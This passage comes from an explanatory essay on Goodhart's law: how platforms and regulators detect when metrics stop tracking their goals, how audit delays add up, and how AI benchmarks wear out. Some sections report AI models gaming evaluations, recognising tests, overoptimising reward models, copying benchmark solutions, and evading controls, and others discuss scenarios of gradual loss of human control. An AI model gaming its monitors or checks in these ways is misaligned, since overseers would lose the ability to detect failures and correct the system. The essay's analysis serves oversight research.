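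One warning sign is sudden saturation, when scores jump towards their maximum. The share of discussions without abuse reports might rise from 85% to 99% in a month. Another is shrinking differences between systems. If every sorting rule the town tries scores between 98% and 99%, the share can no longer help the town choose between them. Scores can also diverge from outcomes, for example if the share keeps rising while the town's mediators receive more disputes between neighbours.

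The essay also gives evidence that test material has leaked into training data. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that it had accidentally mixed several standard benchmarks into the model's training data. A feed has the same problem if survey answers meant for the audit end up in the data used to retrain it.

Saturation and shrinking differences can both occur while a metric still tracks its goal. If residents really had stopped insulting each other, the report-free share would also approach 100% under every rule. The town would then need a more demanding metric, even though the old one had been accurate. A split between scores and outcomes is stronger evidence of a problem because outcomes are measured separately from the metric. The essay gives no thresholds for any of these signs and no figures on how often they precede a failure, so they can justify an earlier audit, but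 their absence is weak grounds for skipping one.

### Sunset clauses and independent review

The essay also proposes a sunset clause for every major evaluation framework, under which a benchmark becomes invalid unless someone periodically shows that it still works. This reverses the usual burden of proof, since most metrics stay in use until somebody demonstrates harm, and the people who benefit from a metric have little reason to look for harm.

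Under the essay's proposal, the evidence would come from periodic independent reviews by several evaluators with different incentives. They would examine why a metric failed before anyone replaced it, an approach the management theorist Chris Argyris called double-loop learning. For example, a platform that switches its metric from comments to viewing time should also ask why it expected recorded activity to reveal what users value.

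Expiry dates have drawbacks. Replacing a metric breaks the historical record, and nobody yet knows how people will game the new one. Reviews can also become a formality. Running the old and new metrics side by side for one audit cycle reduces the problems of switching, and publishing the audit data makes it easier to spot reviews that have become a formality.

The proposal's premise that all metrics decay under enough pressure is too strong. When a metric's errors are normally distributed and independent of the goal, the metric can remain useful under very intense selection. A sunset clause still makes sense in that case, provided a metric that passes its review can stay.

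### What NIST found missing

Organisations that want to follow this procedure will find little to help them. Rao, Keller and colleagues collected the views of more than 200 workshop participants and reviewed 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and published the results in March 2026 as *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*.

Participants said that they had no trusted standards for monitoring methods. They wanted performance baselines and agreed thresholds for how far a system may deviate before somebody has to act. Some didn't know what to do when they found an anomaly. Ground-truth data often arrive late, cost too much or don't exist, and the field lacks settled ways to detect drift. Nobody could say how often to monitor, and one participant asked whether "continuous" monitoring really means continuous.

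Even the survey in the procedure above is hard to run well. Participants warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, so a platform that relies on whoever responds will get a distorted baseline. It has to recruit a panel instead, and probably pay the members.

The gaps are wider still for a dashboard that steers a society. Metrics for whether an AI system benefits people are at an early stage, and incident reports tend to miss small harms spread across thousands of users. Rao and colleagues limited their review to AI systems and the components around them, so it excludes societal indicators such as affective polarisation. But participants did name Goodhart's law as a major challenge, along with the streetlight effect, the habit of searching wherever data are easiest to get.

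The review records what practitioners said they lacked but does not measure how many organisations lack it. Its literature search ended in June 2025, so some of the gaps may have closed since then.

### What regulators require

In the UK, the Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risks on their services and take proportionate steps against them. Platforms must assess the risk of a significant update before releasing it, according to the *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026) from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Ofcom has also sent large platforms legally binding requests for information about their recommender systems. But platforms don't have to tell Ofcom each time they update a risk assessment. In May 2026, five large services promised to tell Ofcom about these updates before making significant changes, which Ofcom described as going beyond their duties.

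Ofcom's codes of practice set out measures that platforms can take to comply, and its *Volume 2 service design and user choice* covers how they should test recommender systems. Burnat and Davidson note that a 2025 consultation went further and recommended collecting safety metrics during these tests. The 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights group, objected in *Holes not fixed* that even the largest and riskiest companies would not always have to include product-test results in their risk assessments.

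Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, announced on 16 November that amended codes had gone to Parliament, with measures to remove illegal content from children's recommender feeds. The codes can take effect only after a 40-day scrutiny period. According to WiredGov's *Ofcom's Additional Duties for Category 1 Services*, Ofcom has also proposed that the largest services assess how likely adults are to encounter content that promotes suicide or eating disorders or incites hatred, and that they check their appeals data for unequal treatment of political viewpoints. Mann (2026), in *Ofcom boost for media literacy*, reports that Ofcom recommends that services regularly assess their design choices and publish the findings, though this is not a legal duty.

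According to Burnat and Davidson, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act make safety evaluation a practical compliance matter for platforms that serve children. The EU's AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents and monitor their products on the market. According to Issues in Science and Technology, these requirements leave open what happens when the monitoring itself stops working.

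The British measures mostly concern exposure to harmful content, and none requires a platform to show that its metrics still track their goals. Ofcom's December 2025 assessment suggests that many platforms would struggle to show this. The risk assessments it reviewed explained little about how companies knew their safety measures worked, and about two thirds named no responsible person, according to WiredGov's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector*.

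Ofcom also checks outcomes by collecting children's reports of what they have seen. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom Issues First Statutory Report On Child Safety* (2026) reports no significant change in the share who encountered harmful content during the first nine months after new duties began in July 2025. The period ended before Ofcom increased its pressure on several platforms in spring 2026, and harmful content fell on some services, including YouTube and Facebook, according to Eastern Eye's *Ofcom raises concerns over social media algorithms*. Without a comparison group, the figures can't show whether the duties had no effect or prevented a rise. But because the figures come from children, they are harder for a platform to manipulate than company logs.

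### When the check becomes a target

That advantage could shrink if Ofcom fined platforms according to children's answers. Companies would then have a reason to study the questionnaire and remove the kinds of content listed in it while neglecting the rest. The same can happen inside a platform. If survey answers are used in training or to set bonuses, the survey becomes a metric, and the feed may learn to show people pleasant posts just before they answer.

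The platform can prevent this by keeping the check separate, using the answers only to decide whether to keep the metric and never for training or setting pay. The drawback is that it then can't use its best information about the goal to improve the system. Gao and colleagues' analysis of reward models suggested that retraining on fresh human feedback can reduce extremal failure, and a platform with a fully separate survey gives up that benefit. Its engineers may also learn that the metric failed without learning why.

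Even if nobody trains on the survey, a bad ranking can pass the check by chance, and repeated submissions make this more likely. Suppose the check wrongly passes one bad ranking in 20. A team that submits 20 bad rankings has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. If each ranking has to pass twice, with different respondents, the chance falls to about 5%, but the surveys cost up to twice as much.

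Alternatively, the platform can use the check sparingly, for example by retraining on some of the answers twice a year and reserving the rest for audits. This stops the system from exploiting the quirks of individual respondents, but it can still exploit flaws in the questions. If people claim to like their opponents because it sounds decent, the reserved answers will contain the same error. The audit therefore needs different questions or a different kind of measurement, and the platform has to keep paying for new ones as the old ones become less reliable.

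Limiting what participants learn from a check can keep it useful for longer. Some machine-learning competitions use leaderboards that show a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best, which makes it harder to improve by trial and error. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies organisations that train a shared model without pooling their data. It combines public and private evaluations with targeted audits and rules that switch automatically when warning indicators become critical. The results fit the paper's theory, but they come from simulations and a small image-recognition experiment, so they are only a starting point for a social platform.

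A large platform should pay for two checks: a survey that it uses sparingly for training and a different measurement that it keeps out of training. A town that can afford only one check should keep it out of training. The town's forum will improve more slowly, but if the town trains on its only check, it may have no way to notice when the metric stops tracking its goal.

### Who does the checking

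Keeping the data separate does little good if the auditors answer to the team whose metric they judge. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that organisations must separate optimising proxies from judging safety, and need feedback independent of the system they are judging. He draws on the history of imperial China, where emperors relied on ministers to tell them what was happening. In one story, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed with him, and he later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer.

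An auditor who depends on the head of the feed for a budget or a promotion faces a milder version of the same choice. To senior managers, a team that hides problems can look the same as one that solves them, because both dashboards show few problems. Niu cites Australia's Robodebt scandal and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which highly digitised governments harmed people for long periods while the public could see little of it.

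Niu's statistical evidence is much weaker than his argument. Across ten countries between 2016 and 2024, a public database was less likely to record any AI incident for a country in a given year when that country's public services were more digitised. The main estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and a version that reaches the 5% level relies on six countries. Niu acknowledges that the data can't show whether those governments were safer or just disclosed fewer incidents.

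The argument for independence doesn't depend on that correlation. Participants in NIST's workshops asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures were so common. Auditors also need independent access to data, which Japanese regulators lacked when they relied on Meta's ad library. A platform's auditors should draw their own samples, hold the raw survey answers and be free to publish without permission. Someone outside the feed team should set their budget for a period longer than a single audit.

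Outside auditors are slower, know less about the system and may need private data that the platform can't legally share. Internal staff can therefore run the frequent checks and help explain what went wrong. But people whose pay and next contract don't depend on the result should run the audit that can halt use of the metric.

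## Estimating how long monitoring can delay severe failure

Auditors usually find a Goodhart failure after it has begun, but a monitoring regime can still delay severe failure. Such a regime is the standing arrangement for checking metrics and changing or dropping those that have decayed. It affects the timing in three ways.

Monitoring can postpone the turning point. If the town's survey of residents shows gains tapering off, the town can stop tightening the sorting rule, so that the forum reaches the turning point later or never. The town can also repair the metric, so that it can tighten the rule further before the goal starts to fall.

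Monitoring can also shorten the time spent beyond the turning point, because the town notices the damage sooner and reverses course.

The third effect is harmful, because when somebody games the monitor as well as the metric, monitoring hides the failure. Managers who trust a clean audit may then push harder on the metric than they would have without one. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to cheat their emissions test, but Issues in Science and Technology points out that training can teach AI models to do well under test conditions without anyone intending it, and that there is evidence that leading models can recognise an evaluation.

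### Adding up the delays

The time a system spends beyond its turning point is the sum of three delays:

time beyond the turning point = audit delay + detection delay + response delay.

The audit delay runs from the turning point to the start of the next audit. The detection delay runs from the start of that audit until someone establishes that the metric has failed, and the response delay runs from then until the harmful optimisation stops.

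Suppose a platform audits its hostility index every three months. The turning point can fall anywhere between two audits, so the average wait for the next audit is 1.5 months. The survey takes a month, and repeating it with new respondents takes another. If each audit misses the failure one time in five, the platform needs an average of 0.25 extra audits, which adds 0.75 months. Managers then take two months to agree to restore the old ranking and do it.

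| Delay | What takes the time | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Waiting for the next quarterly audit | 1.5 |
| Detection | Survey (1), repeat (1), missed audits (0.75) | 2.75 |
| Response | Agreeing on the old ranking and restoring it | 2 |
| Total | | 6.25 |

Whether 6.25 months is quick enough depends on how fast the platform optimises. On the curve used earlier for extremal failure, *G* = *M* − 0.1*M*², the goal peaks at *M* = 5 and returns to its starting value of zero at *M* = 10. If the platform raises *M* by one point every two months, it has ten months between the turning point and severe failure. After 6.25 of them, *M* is about 8.1 and the goal has dropped from 2.5 to 1.5, which is not yet a severe failure. If the platform raises *M* by one point every month, it has only five months, and by the time it responds the goal has fallen to −1.4, below its starting value.

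At the faster pace, the platform could audit monthly, which cuts the total delay to 4.75 months and leaves the goal at 0.24, barely above its starting level. Or it could keep quarterly audits and agree in advance to restore the old ranking within a week of a confirmed failure, which cuts the delay to about 4.5 months and leaves the goal at about 0.5. The advance agreement works slightly better than monthly audits, which triple the number of surveys, and it costs far less.

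A gamed monitor changes the total much more than either. If each audit has only a 10% chance of catching the failure, an average of nine audits miss it before one succeeds, and the total rises from 6.25 months to 32.5. Even that estimate assumes the audits are independent. If the same trick fools every audit, the platform learns of the failure only when someone outside notices.

The 6.25-month figure is probably too low as well. Just after a peak, the goal has hardly fallen, so the first audit is the one most likely to miss the failure. At the slower pace, the goal has lost only 0.2 of its 2.5 points three months after the peak. Waiting for a measurable fall therefore leads to a long detection delay, so a platform should react when the gains flatten.

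### Replacing metrics that wear out

A platform that drops a failed metric usually adopts another. How long it can keep doing so depends on whether each metric lasts as long as the one before. The following model illustrates this with hypothetical numbers.

If the first metric lasts *L* months and every later one lasts a fraction *r* of its predecessor's lifetime, all of them together last

*L* + *rL* + *r*²*L* + … = *L*/(1 − *r*) months.

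| Lifetime compared with the previous metric | All metrics together, if the first lasts 24 months |
|---|---|
| The same | No limit |
| 90% | 240 months |
| 75% | 96 months |
| 50% | 48 months |

If the first metric lasts two years and each later one lasts half as long as the one before, the platform will get no more than four years of use from its metrics, however many it invents.

Building and validating a replacement also takes time, perhaps six months. If the platform starts this work only when the old metric fails, it has a valid metric for 24 months out of every 30, even if every metric lasts equally long. If each metric lasts half as long as the one before, the platform has a valid metric for 42 of the first 60 months, and the fourth metric takes six months to build and validate but lasts only three. During the gaps, the platform has to either stop optimising or use a metric it knows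 is wrong.

A team can avoid most gaps by starting work on each replacement the day its predecessor goes live. The replacement will then be ready in time as long as the current metric lasts at least six months. If each metric lasts half as long as the one before, the first gap comes after 45 months. Preparing several metrics in advance would extend coverage slightly, but not past 48 months in total.

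The model also assumes that the platform drops each metric as soon as it fails. If the platform took 6.25 months to drop a metric that had been valid for three, the metric would steer the feed for about twice as long after failing as before. Replacing metrics therefore stops being worthwhile well before their lifetimes reach zero.

### Repeated replacement in reward models

AI developers already replace metrics in this way when they train language models. In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model on human preferences, optimise the language model against it, collect preferences on the new answers, and train another reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds. They used a reward model of 7 billion parameters as the goal, in place of human judges. The metrics were reward models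 about a hundredth of its size, and each round added preferences on 1,000 instructions.

In the first round, the goal score collapsed and turned negative once the language model had reached a KL divergence of about 200 from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at that distance under every method of combining old and new data that the researchers compared from a fresh start. The later metrics therefore withstood more pressure than the first, the opposite of what would happen if each metric lasted half as long as the one before. But the gains faded after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in the fourth.

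The results depended on two choices. Training each new reward model on all the preferences collected so far, which by the fourth round meant four times as much data, worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Restarting the language model from its original version in every round was the most robust approach. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest version, the model overoptimised again in the second round, and its average goal score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Blending the latest version with an earlier one helped on average but did not fix the worst runs.

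A society cannot restart from an earlier version of itself, even if it keeps its old data. The judge's criteria in this experiment also stayed fixed, and nothing the language model wrote could change them, whereas a feed can change what its users want.

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that retraining can also make matters worse. The language model produces the answers that its next reward model is trained on. If it concentrates on answers that the current reward model overrates, the feedback on them can reinforce the reward model's errors instead of correcting them. In a simulation with 4,000 rounds, standard training first approached the best behaviour and then drifted away from it.

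This was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the goal. The simulated reward model also learned from only the latest 50 examples. Each round added five, so each example was dropped after ten rounds. Wolf and colleagues' best arrangement kept every example, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

The proposed remedy makes the language model account for how its answers will change the reward model. One simple version compares each answer's score before and after the latest retraining. If an answer's score has just dropped from 8 to 6, it was probably overrated, so training discounts it further. With a 1-billion-parameter language model, a version of this correction won 242 comparisons against standard training and lost 201, with 374 ties. Another version, which got better information about the goal by consulting the simulated judge directly,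 won by a wider margin, 440 to 256.

These experiments give some support to the hopeful version of the replacement model, provided somebody outside the system supplies fresh judgements, the metric can represent the goal, and a clean restart is possible. But they measure lifetimes in training steps, which can't be converted into months of a society's time.

### How fast AI benchmarks wear out

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, have lifetimes that can be measured in months. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. A model writes a fix for each bug, and automated tests check whether it works. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 and gave it up about 18 months later, on 23 February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

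One reason was contamination, which made the benchmark less valid over time. The bugs and their fixes were public, so they had ended up in training data. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks.

The other, older reason was that many of the problems were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them, which is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole set. For example, some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned. If models could pass the faulty problems only by having seen the answers, the highest score possible without seeing them was about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so their slow progress over the previous six months was weak evidence about their ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the company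 considered almost impossible.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but retracted the recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The recommendation had lasted less than five months. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken.

The scores could have raised suspicion earlier. Human reviewers marked 34.1% of the tasks as broken. In 9.4% of tasks the main fault was that the tests were too lax, which leaves roughly a quarter of all tasks where a correct solution could fail. An honest model would therefore score about 75% at most, unless it guessed the unstated requirements, but the best model scored 80.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis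 had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Anyone who runs a metric can work out the highest score that honest behaviour could earn and investigate scores above it.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, stopped being useful for a different reason. The best model solved 6.3% of it in July 2025, according to *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Leon Oliver Wolf, 2025). GPT-6 Astra scored 98% in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The test had distinguished between leading models for about 14 months.

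Most of that rise was real progress. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, so leaked answers could have inflated its models' scores. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems withheld from OpenAI and only 25% of the others. With so few problems, the difference could be chance, but leaked answers would have produced the opposite pattern. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar result for an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, which solved eight problems, five of them withheld.

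| Benchmark | Period of use | Months | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 to February 2026 | 18 | Leaked answers, and tests faulty from the start |
| SWE-Bench Pro, as OpenAI's recommended test | February to July 2026 | Under 5 | Tasks faulty from the start |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 to September 2026 | 14 | Models solved nearly all of it |

FrontierMath Tier 4 ended because models had outgrown it, so its lifetime doesn't belong in the replacement model. The other two lifetimes fell from 18 months to 4.5, which gives *r* = 0.25 and a combined lifetime of only 24 months. The 4.5 months, however, reflect how quickly OpenAI checked SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks were already faulty when the company recommended it. OpenAI says that such flaws have become easier to find because AI models can now inspect tests and solutions at scale. Shorter lifetimes may therefore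 mean faster decay or better monitoring, and two cases are too few to show which.

Much of the delay in correcting a benchmark can pass before anyone looks at it closely, as happened with Epoch AI's FrontierMath. Epoch AI had originally estimated that 7% of the problems were erroneous. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that on 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, came out a month later and addressed errors in 42% of problems. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7. The errors had been there for ten months before the announcement, and correcting them took another month.

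Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* already gives mathematicians a harder test, made up of 68 problems that nobody had solved by August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them on a budget of $300 per problem. A model can't have memorised answers that didn't exist, and a computer program can check every proof. The speed at which AI researchers replace their tests is a poor guide to how fast a society could replace its own, because no such program can check social outcomes such as whether neighbours get along.

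### The argument that monitoring will fall behind

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made the best-known case for a slow failure in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He argues that AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure than goals they can't. A police force, for example, can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging reports. Christiano expects people to notice such problems and patch the proxies for a while. As the systems become more complex, he expects people to lose the ability to see what is going wrong, and eventually to correct it. The detection time in the delay sum would therefore grow until people no longer detect the problems at all.

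*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, bears on whether people can respond to what monitoring detects. Economies and governments have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, people lose some of the leverage they would need to change course. This can happen without any single system seizing power. A dashboard could show the decline accurately while nobody was in a position to act on it.

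*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of automating a task falls rapidly as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result still depends on human time. More and more work therefore becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Companies have good reason to deploy unverified AI, because they keep the profits and pass much of the risk to everyone else.

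The supply of human checkers may shrink at the same time. Junior staff no longer do the routine work that would have made them experts, and experts turn what they know into training data for their replacements. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI used to check another AI may share its blind spots and so create false confidence. The economy could then produce more and more output that looks good on every measure but satisfies people less.

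This argument is stronger for individual tasks than for audits, because an auditor doesn't have to check more posts when a platform publishes more. A random sample of 99 communities is about as informative on a platform with a million communities as on one with a thousand. Output that is easy to produce overwhelms an audit in two situations. The first is when serious failures are rare, because samples usually miss them. If one post in 100,000 incites violence, a random sample of 1,000 posts has about a 1% chance of containing one. The second is when each case takes an expert weeks to judge, so that even 99 cases may be too many.

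Maier and colleagues give another reason to expect AI systems to game the monitor itself. Controls rule out some behaviour that would score well, so strong optimisation favours systems that get around the controls, possibly before anyone tries to correct those systems. Maier and colleagues consider the resulting loss of control irreversible. This argument applies far more to autonomous AI agents than to a program that sorts posts.

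### The argument that institutions can keep up

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will transform society and keep improving quickly. But they expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, which is much slower than AI improves. That would leave time to reform institutions, and they recommend doing this and making society more resilient.

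Their point about slow adoption applies better to hospitals and courts than to social media feeds. A hospital has to retrain staff and rewrite procedures before an AI system changes how it treats patients. A platform can change what hundreds of millions of people see overnight, without those people having to adopt anything. Political hostility may still grow slowly, though, because people's attitudes may be slow to change. If they take years to shift, a platform has years to notice the problem, provided it measures something that changes before attitudes do.

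The benchmark record is somewhat encouraging. OpenAI published evidence against a test it had helped to create, and then against the one it had recommended. Epoch AI corrected its own problems. But both had customers or rivals who might have found the faults anyway, and neither had to give up revenue by admitting them, whereas a platform that discovers its engagement metric is harmful may have to.

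Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even if AI capabilities grow faster than institutions' ability to control them, control may still be adequate, because the safeguards may have started with a wide margin. Equally, a gap between capability and control that stays the same may have been unsafe all along. They also argue that delegating decisions to AI becomes permanent disempowerment only when people lose every realistic way of taking the decisions back.

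Catalini and colleagues think society can avoid the bad outcome if it expands verification along with AI, for example by funding verification as a public good and making companies liable for the harm their systems cause. This view is less fatalistic than their model first suggests, but much of the dispute is about whether anyone will take these steps in time.

### Speed, reversibility and control of the measure

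The delay sum makes the disagreement about speed more precise. Suppose the platform has ten months between the turning point and severe failure today, but doubles the pace of optimisation every year. The margin shrinks to 5 months after one year, 2.5 after two and 1.25 after three. With a monitoring delay of 6.25 months, the platform can no longer respond in time after about 8 months. If it cuts the delay to 2 months, it reaches that point after about 28 months. In general, the extra time is

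doubling time × log₂(old delay/new delay),

which here comes to 20 months.

Each further halving of the monitoring delay postpones severe failure by only one more doubling time, and the delay can't shrink indefinitely. AI can analyse a survey in minutes, but people still need time to answer it and to form the attitudes it measures. Slowing the optimisation has a larger effect. If the pace doubles every two years instead of every year, the same improvement in monitoring postpones failure by 40 months. Those who expect institutions to keep up are therefore relying on slow deployment as much as on good audits, while those who expect failure assume that competition will prevent a slowdown.

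A late response helps only if the damage can be reversed. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, restarting from the original model worked, but continuing from an overoptimised one often didn't. The X experiment suggests that the effects of feeds can be similarly hard to reverse, since switching the algorithm off did not undo its political effects. Where that happens, the platform has to rely on delaying the turning point.

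Whether monitoring delays failure or hides it depends on who controls the measure. Iterated training worked when the language model could not influence the judge. A platform that writes its own survey, chooses the respondents and decides when to publish has no judge outside its influence. Optimists usually assume that independent auditors will have access to the data, while Christiano's scenario assumes that the measured systems gradually shape what everyone, including the auditors, can see. In the short run, control of the measure matters more than how often audits happen. In the earlier example, a gamed monitor delayed detection by over two more years, far longer than the delay added by auditing quarterly instead of monthly.

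### How to measure the delay

Nobody appears to have published a direct estimate of how long monitoring delays severe failure in a whole society. The months given above are illustrative and show how the parts of such an estimate fit together. Real figures would have to come from a trial.

A platform could recruit several hundred fairly separate communities, such as town forums, rank posts in all of them by the same metric, and increase the pressure on the same schedule. It would randomly assign half to quarterly audits and half to annual ones. Within each half, it would randomly assign each community to be audited by the platform or by an outside body. An independent panel would survey residents every month and keep its results from both the platform and the auditors. The panel's data would show when each community passed its turning point and when, if ever, the goal fell below its starting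 level. Comparing those dates with the audit records would give all three delays and show how often an audit missed a problem.

The trial would measure the time until severe failure. It would need about 4 × 2.80²/(ln 2)² = 65 severe failures to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a monitoring regime that halves their rate. If a quarter of the communities fail severely during the trial, it would need about 260 communities.

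Letting communities fail for the sake of a study would be hard to justify, so a safety board would see the panel's results and restore the old ranking as soon as a community fell below its starting level. The pressure would have to rise slowly enough for the board to act in time, so the trial would provide little evidence about very fast optimisation. It would also miss effects that spread through national politics and the press, because these reach every community whatever its audit schedule. Comparing countries that introduce independent audits in different years would capture more of those effects, but there would be far fewer cases, and the countries would differ in many other ways.

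As a cheaper first step, regulators could require a record for each metric that a large platform retires, showing when the platform adopted it, when its link to the goal probably broke, when someone first found evidence of the break, and when the platform stopped using it. A few dozen such records would show whether most of the delay comes from not looking, not noticing or not acting, and whether later metrics lose their link to the goal faster than earlier ones.
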